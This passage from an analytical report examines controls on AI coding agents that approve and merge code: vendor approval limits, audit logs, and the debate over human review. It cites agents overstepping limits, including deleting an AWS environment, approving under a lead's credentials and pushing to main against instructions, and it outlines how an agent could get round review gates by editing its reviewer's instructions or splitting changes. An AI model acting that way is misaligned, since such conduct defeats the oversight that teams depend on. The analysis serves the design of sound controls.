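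This approval covers only deployments that go through GitHub, so it wouldn't have blocked direct actions such as Kiro's deletion of the AWS environment or the Replit agent's database command. The shop has to keep credentials for the live configuration console away from the agent or add an approval step to the console.

### Which agents may approve and merge

Vendors set different limits on their own products. The entries for Copilot and Cursor's approval tool come from the vendors' current pages. The entries for Cursor's merge queue and for Devin, Cognition's coding agent, are based on documentation that Farrag and Saber collected on 16 August 2026.

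| Product | Approval | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Cannot approve, and the requester's approval of its work doesn't count | Cannot merge, so a person must |
| Copilot code review | Can approve if an administrator allows it | Only reviews |
| Cursor | Can approve up to a level of risk that the team sets | Its merge queue can merge if the repository gives it the necessary rights |
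| Devin | Vendor recommends review by a person | Users can merge or turn on automatic merging in Devin's interface |
| Claude Code | Auto mode by default blocks the agent from approving its own pull request | Auto mode by default blocks merges that no person has approved, and outside it the vendor only advises review |

The ban on merging applies to Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. The separate Copilot app has a feature called agent merge. According to Farrag and Saber, a user can tell a Copilot session to read a pull request, fix whatever is blocking it, and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow.

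Copilot code review could originally only comment. On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators authorize it to approve pull requests (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default. When it is on, Copilot's approval counts toward the required number of approvals, and GitHub dismisses it after a new commit, as it would a person's. Repository administrators can restrict Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, so the shop could allow them for help pages but not for payment code.

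A few days earlier, GitHub had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. With both features on, one Copilot product could write a change and another could approve it. GitHub announced no exception for this case. If that approval counts, the person who requested the work could merge the change without anyone else reviewing it, even though the requester's own approval doesn't count. Requiring approval from a human code owner prevents this.

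According to GitHub, Copilot code review also takes its instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An agent can therefore change its reviewer's instructions by editing them in its own pull request. This matters little while Copilot only comments, but it matters more once Copilot's approval counts toward those required to merge.

Cursor handles this differently. Its approval tool uses the version of the policy on the destination branch, or requires a person's review if it can't determine that version. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes how the tool reaches a decision:

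1. It classifies the risk of the change, if the team has turned on risk scoring.
2. It looks for files named `APPROVAL_POLICY.md` in the directory of each changed file and in the directories above it. The closest one takes priority.
3. It waits up to about eight minutes for Cursor's other review agents, if the team has chosen to use their findings.
4. It approves the pull request only if the change meets the team's criteria, stays within the maximum risk, and has no findings that need a person's review.

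A model with no information about double charges could easily rate a one-line change to the retry limit, from 3 to 5, as low risk. The shop could add a policy file to its payments directory that requires a person to approve every change there, and this would override the general risk limit.

Cursor's tool has some weaknesses as a control. It decides without another review agent's findings if that agent has skipped the latest commit or hasn't started on it. By default, it also reports a successful check when it finishes without approving, so a team that requires this check for merging must turn on the setting that makes the check fail in that case. Only administrators can edit the tool's configuration on Enterprise plans, but any member can on Team plans, where the developer who wants a merge could raise the risk limit.

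Cursor publishes a prompt template, *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, that allows an agent to approve changes of low or very low risk but never those of high risk. It also tells the agent not to approve changes that require a code owner's review. The model may not follow these instructions, but if GitHub requires a human code owner's approval, the merge stays blocked even when the agent approves by mistake.

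### How binding the vendors' controls are

Farrag and Saber examined 121 documents to find out what the makers of Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code publish about such controls. The documents include product documentation, GitHub's pages on platform controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each mechanism, they asked whether it holds up the work until a check takes place and whether a person does that check.

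| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work must wait | Required approvals, approval of test runs on Copilot's code | Required tests, Cursor's approval below a risk limit |
| Work can continue | Advice to review before merging | Comments from Cursor's and Devin's review agents |

A platform that "requires review" may block some changes without ensuring that a person reads every change. Cursor's tool won't approve a change above its risk limit, but no person has to look at changes below it. A required approval doesn't guarantee careful reading either. By default, GitHub doesn't run tests on Copilot's code until someone with write access clicks a button, and Farrag and Saber point out that the click works even if that person hasn't read the code.

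Of the 18 mechanisms in the main comparison, 15 block or pause the agent's work. For 13 of these, the vendor describes a way for users to turn the mechanism on or off, or for someone to get permission to bypass it. The two exceptions are GitHub's ban on Copilot cloud agent approving or merging its own pull request, and Devin's request for approval before each deployment through its hosting service. Both have limits, because Copilot's app offers agent merge and Devin's hosting service is off for enterprise customers.

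The figure of 13 includes controls that are off until someone enables them. The study covers what vendors document, not how customers configure their repositories, so the figure doesn't show that teams usually work without these controls. It does show that customers who buy an agent and a code platform still have to set up most of the controls themselves. For nine of the 15 mechanisms, no vendor stated the default outright, so Farrag and Saber inferred it from instructions such as "enable" or "select".

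The classification seems fairly reliable, since a second person independently repeated part of it and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. The total of 15 is less certain. Four of the mechanisms hold up work only in an optional mode, and without them the total would be 11. The claims that a vendor's documentation contains no such rule are the weakest, since later checks overturned five of the original eight. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

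Farrag and Saber also compared these controls with the vendors' terms of service. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it, while Cursor also sells a tool that evaluates and approves changes. The two are compatible, since a user can delegate a task and remain responsible for it, but the approval on the pull request doesn't show whether the user evaluated the change.

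### What the platform records about agents

GitHub's audit log, a record of actions across an organization, has a field called `actor_is_agent` that marks whether an AI agent performed an action. Another field, `agent_session_id`, links an action to the session in which it occurred, but Farrag and Saber found it listed only for the creation of pull requests. An auditor therefore can't rely on that field to find the session for an approval or a merge.

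The agent field is useful only if GitHub identifies the actor as an agent. Cursor's automations, for example, run under the account of the user who set them up or under a shared service account, and Farrag and Saber found no documentation that GitHub marks such accounts as agents. This is another reason to give each agent its own identity, although the shop should test whether GitHub marks its agent's actions.

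The log's entry for a submitted review also has no field that distinguishes an approval from a comment, and GitHub keeps these entries for only 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that nobody could determine from this record, seven months after a merge, who had endorsed the change. Their conclusion does not extend to all of GitHub's records, because Manji read the state of each review from the pull requests themselves. An investigator should use both sources, and an organization that needs log entries for longer than 180 days has to export them before they expire.

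Commits made by agents have no standard label. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming its model as co-author, but users can turn this off. Neither GitHub nor the Git project has defined a format for such lines.

Supply-chain standards can add signed evidence. The shop could use in-toto, for example, to get a signed statement that a particular identity ran the payment test. SLSA is a set of requirements for producing trustworthy software. Its working draft on source code, as Manji summarizes it, calls for two trusted persons to agree to each change on a protected branch.

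The SLSA requirement is closer to separation of duties than an in-toto statement is, because it concerns whether people agreed. But both depend on correctly identifying who took each action. If an agent signs or approves with the manager's credentials, the manager's name will appear in the evidence, and any signature will be valid.

### What the configuration costs

The initial setup for one repository takes fairly little work. Charlie Labs notes that GitHub's team requirements work only in repositories that belong to an organization, and that not every GitHub plan supports them. Maintaining the setup across many repositories is more work. Mikhalev points out that a required check has to match the name of a test job in each repository, so renaming a job blocks every merge in that repository until someone updates the rule.

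Someone who works alone can't provide the second approval, so Mikhalev requires neither reviews nor checks in his repositories. His workflow for dependency updates starts only when the tests have finished. This avoids the failure in GitHub's recipe, but it doesn't give him separation of duties, which would require another person.

Larger teams have enough people to approve changes, but doing so takes time. If Bashi AI had required a person to give the approvals that agents submitted in the lead's name, its team would have had to make about five more decisions a day during the two weeks of full enforcement. Changing the code after approval adds more work. Of the 106 approvals that GitHub dismissed at Bashi AI, 29 were dismissed only because someone had brought the branch up to date. One engineer told Manji that approving the same code again took almost no effort and added little.

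The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour before the rule took effect to 21.7 hours afterwards. Manji doesn't attribute the increase to the rule, because in the same weeks the team also changed its tests and merge process and worked through a backlog. The figures don't separate time spent waiting for approval from other delays.

Holding back test runs delays Copilot, which can't check whether its change works until someone clicks the button. GitHub acknowledges the delay, and since March 2026 it has let administrators remove this step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). It warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets. The shop could remove the step if its test jobs have no write permissions or access to secrets, and still require a person's approval before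 the merge.

Some tools also need exceptions that weaken the gate. Cursor's merge queue, which lines up approved changes and merges them, works only if the repository lets Cursor's app bypass its merge restrictions. The shop would then depend on Cursor to apply the conditions that GitHub had enforced. With some of the queue's time-saving options, a pull request whose changes were merged may appear on GitHub as closed instead of merged. Manji's calculation starts from GitHub's list of merged pull requests, so it would miss these changes unless the shop also checked the queue's records.

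## Whether a person must accept every change

Now that agents write much of the code, engineers disagree about whether a person should still have to accept every change. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that this requirement no longer makes sense for most work. He proposes that independent agents review and approve changes, and that people get involved only when an agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a stated level of risk. He presents no new data, relying instead on earlier studies and reasoning about costs, but several companies have since published figures relevant to his argument.

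### More changes than people can read

Monperrus expects a team that adds agents but keeps human approval to face an ever-longer review queue. As an extreme example, Manji cites Anthropic's October 2026 post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, which reports more than 30,000 merges a day. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, gives the same figure and puts the May average at about 2,500. Reading 30,000 changes a day at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or the full working day of 625 people.

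Anthropic's main repository had also outgrown Git, the standard version-control system, which normally gives every machine a full copy of the history. That history had reached almost 100 GB, and automated tests checked out the code about 25 million times a day. Anthropic replaced Git with its own system, Scion, in which servers store the history and merge changes, and each machine fetches only the files it needs.

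The redesign also changes when tests run. A merge queue tests approved changes against the latest main branch before merging them, but Anthropic found that locking the whole repository to do this doesn't work when thousands of changes merge in parallel. It therefore focuses on automated tests between merge and deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. An auditor would then have to check for a passing test before deployment instead of before the merge.

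Few organizations are anywhere near this volume. At Bashi AI, replacing the agents' approvals with human ones would have added only about five human decisions a day. Human approval can also keep up with fast work. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week sprint in which Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes written by Claude. People approved every change, and Anthropic says none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. The team also tried risky changes on employees first, so approval alone can't explain the result, and nobody has published how long the approvers spent on each change.

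### What a hurried approval adds

Monperrus calls human approvals of agents' code rubber stamps, because the code looks right, the tests pass, and careful reading takes too long. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the same habit at Google, where developers facing a stream of small requests began to click "Approve" by reflex. Reviews were often brief before agents wrote code, too. Farrag and Saber cite a study of Google by Sadowski and colleagues in which more than 80 per cent of changes went through at most one round of comments.

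*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after the company introduced an automated reviewer. The increase shows that agents comment more, but not how many of their comments were right. A person may also read a sound change closely and leave no comment.

Comment counts also leave out part of what reviewers do. The two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews mattered when they checked a change against something outside the code differences. For the shop's retry limit, that could be a colleague's knowledge that the payment provider doesn't always recognize a repeated request. These are only two opinions, but they fit the earlier evidence on rules and facts that agents can't see.

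Monperrus also thinks agents can serve the other purposes of review, for example by writing an explanation of each change for the rest of the team. He concedes that colleagues would talk less and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate. But an explanation spreads knowledge only if someone reads it, and required approval at least makes one colleague open the change.

An organization can make approval less hurried by reserving close reading for the changes that need it. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a team whose review bot recommends how much human effort to spend on each change, from minimal to high. The bot can request revisions but never approves a change, and a person signs off on every one.

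### Whether automated review catches more

Monperrus's evidence for agents' ability comes partly from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real programming issues. Top agents solved more than 70 per cent of its tasks by late 2025. But writing a fix is different from noticing a fault in someone else's, so the studies he cites on automated reviewers are more relevant. They found that the reviewers' comments were comparable to those of trained people on a substantial part of the test material.

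Anthropic's Claude Code team has published the most detail about how such a process works. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. The required tests must pass before a merge, unlike in the practice described for Anthropic's main repository. New behavior is usually behind a feature flag, which lets engineers turn it off without a new release, and employees use it before customers do.

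From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team changed many parts of its process in this period, so the figures can't isolate the effect of asking fewer people for approval.

Meta reports even larger differences for RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. In *RADAR at Meta*, Vaughan (2026) reports that the changes RADAR approved were reverted one third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. He points out that RADAR approves only changes it has classified as low-risk, which should fail less often whoever reviews them. He also reports that the median time to close a change fell by more than 330 per cent, which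 is impossible as written, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

Human review doesn't keep failures down by itself either. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the software company's merges rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level, with people still reviewing the changes its agent wrote without supervision. Incidents rose to 1.7 times their 2024 average in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.9 times in the second. The company concludes that incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes.

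All these figures come from companies describing their own work, and none compares similar changes with and without a human approver. A fair test would take changes in the same risk class, send a random half to a person, and compare how many faults from each half reached customers. Until someone runs that test, the claim that automated review catches more faults rests on argument and some favorable but confounded data.

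### Shared blind spots

Suppose one reviewing agent misses 10 per cent of faults. Adding a second with the same miss rate would reduce the share missed to 1 per cent if the two missed faults independently, but would leave it at 10 per cent if they missed the same ones. Agents built on the same model probably fall in between, and the result also depends on whether that model wrote the code.

Monperrus accepts this objection. He proposes using several models, requiring them to agree, and training reviewing agents to say when they don't know. These measures may help, but he offers no measurement of how often different models make the same mistakes. Different models can also miss the same fault because none of them has the information that would reveal it.

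A human reviewer, too, can miss what an agent missed if she mainly checks its findings, as one Bashi AI engineer did. Boonstra's team attaches an agent-written guide to each pull request that lists possible breakages and assesses the risk. Such a guide saves time, but a reviewer who wants an independent opinion should look at the code or the ticket before reading the guide.

### Who answers for a change

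Many people would keep human approval even if agents found more bugs, because an agent can't be held responsible. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, agree that a person needs to answer for a change, but they argue that an approval doesn't achieve this unless the approver can understand what she approves. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision `D` as follows:

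`vacuum(D) ⇔ occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(authority(E, D) ∧ capacity(E, D))`

The decision took effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. That capacity depends on time, attention and access to the code and its context.

They compare the rate at which changes need approval, `G`, with the rate at which a person can understand them, `H`. Suppose a developer needs 20 minutes to understand a change and has three hours a day for review, so `H` is nine changes a day. She can answer for every change if agents produce nine a day, but if they produce 36, she has five minutes for each and starts to rely on signs such as a passing test. Her name is on every approval, but she couldn't explain most of the changes. They think adding more automated tests can make this worse, because a row of passing tests is quicker to read than the code.

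Romanchuk and Bondar give definitions and reasoning but no measurements. They say review stops working as a basis for decisions once `G` exceeds `H` by some factor, but they don't estimate that factor. They also assume the reviewer has to approve everything. A developer with 36 changes could read nine properly and leave the others waiting, if her employer accepts the delay.

Their three remedies are to limit the number of changes, to make someone responsible for a batch or a whole system, or to let software decide while holding the organization liable for the consequences. Monperrus's proposal is closest to the last, though he would still require a named person for regulated code. He thinks ethical questions belong in the design stage and in monitoring after release, not in required code review.

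The law leaves most companies free to decide whether a person must accept every change. Farrag and Saber note that the European Union's AI Act requires organizations using high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to competent people, but its classification does not place coding agents among those systems. The duty to have a second person approve a software change therefore usually comes from the company's own rules and its promises to customers and auditors.

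### Harms that a revert can't undo

Code can be reverted quickly, but its effects often can't. Boonstra asked an agent to create a button, and the agent clicked it while testing. The click reached an old email agent that had no safeguards, and fifty colleagues received false messages that removing the button would not have unsent. The shop can likewise change the retry limit back to 3 in a minute, but customers it has charged twice need refunds, and some may not return.

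Few people dispute that a person should approve some changes. Monperrus himself reserves high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for people. In *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, wants lawyers to judge legal risk and specialists to review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system handles less trusted input. She also wants product managers and designers involved in matters of taste. She expects the list to change as models improve.

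The Claude Code team turned this preference into rules. One classifier assigns each change a risk level. A second can flag a change for another person's opinion even when its risk level doesn't require one.

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, instructions given to the model | One |
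| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

Changes to certain paths in the repository always need a person's approval. The rules set the number of approvers but don't require an approver to be a code owner. Code owners are described as writing a file for reviewers about what matters in their part of the code. The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. A company that has promised its auditor that a second person will approve changes would have to change that promise before adopting this goal.

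Anthropic's public products have moved the same way. When the company introduced its Code Review tool, it said that approving pull requests was "still a human call". By November 2026 it offered Claude Approvals, which approves routine changes under a policy the customer's team writes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Anthropic recommends that most customers start it in observe-only mode. The company also warns, in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, that the tool may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. GitHub and Cursor have added comparable approvals.

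### Classes of change approved in advance

IT service management, the discipline of running computer systems for their users, has long had a compromise between requiring approval for every change and requiring it for none. Someone with authority can approve a type of routine, well-understood and low-risk change, called a standard change, and staff can then make each change of that type without asking again. Typical examples are resetting a password and replacing a failed disk with the same model.

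The same idea can cover agents' work if the class of changes has clear limits, an owner and checks afterwards. Meta sets unusually specific limits. RADAR excludes code covered by US financial-reporting law, sensitive infrastructure and changes that someone has already rejected. For its automated code-restructuring system, Meta reviews 60 days of risk history, caps changes at 2,000 a day, and permanently bars procedures that have caused trouble.

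VirtusLab, a software consultancy, reports that the retailer Zalando automatically approves 33 per cent of its pull requests as low-risk. It also describes a useful rule at Miro, which makes online whiteboards. Miro takes the higher of two ratings, one from fixed rules about file paths and one from an AI review:

`risk = max(path rule, AI rating)`

An AI review can therefore raise the risk rating but never lower it. If the shop's path rule rates everything in its payments folder high-risk, the new retry limit stays high-risk whatever the result of the AI review.

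Romanchuk and Bondar's second remedy is to have an owner answer for a class of changes. She needs to know which changes the class allows, how they can fail and how quickly the team would notice, but she does not need to understand every line of every change.

The shop can sort most changes by whether the team can undo the effects and how many people a change could reach. The table applies both criteria to five changes.

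| Change | Can the team undo the effects? | Who could it reach? | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | Yes, in minutes | A few readers | An agent may approve, and the owner samples later |
| Add a new order-history layout behind a flag | Yes, by turning off the flag | Employees first, then all customers | An agent may approve the merge, and a person approves the wider release |
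| Delete a former employee's saved reports | No, unless a backup works | A few colleagues | One person other than the requester approves |
| Raise the payment retry limit from 3 to 5 | The code yes, the double charges only by refund | Any customer whose payment fails | The payments manager authorizes the work and a payment specialist approves the code |
| Delete order records older than seven years | No, unless a backup works | Every long-standing customer, and the tax authorities | Two people approve after testing the backup |

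The number of changed lines would be a poor guide to whether a person must accept a change, since the retry limit is the smallest edit in the table after the spelling correction. A person must accept the new layout only when its reach grows. The two deletions differ in reach, but in both cases people should find out whether the backup has failed before they delete anything, not afterwards, as reportedly happened to the Swedish television show.

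The owner can check whether the limits work by reading a random sample of the changes. Suppose agents merge 200 pre-approved changes in a month and she reads 30. If ten of the 200 didn't belong in the pre-approved class, she would have about an 81 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If only one didn't belong, the chance would be 15 per cent. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal a badly drawn class but will probably miss a single dangerous change, which is another reason to pre-approve only changes whose effects the team can undo.

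### Telling an exception from a bypass

A merge without human approval looks the same on the code platform whether the organization allowed it or not. Three questions separate the cases:

1. Did someone with authority over the procedure authorize the exception?
2. Did that person record it before the change took effect?
3. Could the agent widen it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the change is a bypass, even if it works. The third question is about whether the limits are real. An agent that widens an exception and uses the extra room has bypassed the procedure. An agent that could do this but hasn't may have made only legitimate changes, but the organization is relying on its restraint.

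One company's process, as described in *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, meets all three conditions. A script classifies each pull request by risk. A low-risk one needs a single approval, which may come from an AI reviewer, and a high-risk one needs approval from a person other than the author. Changes to the script and its criteria also count as high-risk, so an agent can't redefine a payment change as routine without a person's approval. Labels record which changes an AI approved, and the team looks at them every week.

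Bashi AI's arrangement does less well. The lead had authority over the workflow, but the team had recorded no rule that let an agent decide whether to approve a change, so any approval that a session decided alone fails the second question. The arrangement fails the third because the sessions could also change branch protection.

The Karakun developer's agent failed more clearly, because it pushed an urgent fix to the main branch despite its instructions when nobody had declared any exception that it could widen.

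An agent can widen an exception without changing the rule. It could split a large change into small ones that each count as low-risk, or describe a change in a way that leads the classifier to underrate its risk. A daily cap limits the damage from splitting, and fixed path rules limit the damage from misleading descriptions. Claude Approvals follows a policy file on the repository's default branch, so a team that lets Claude approve changes to that file also lets it approve changes to its own limits. Requiring a human code owner for the file prevents this.
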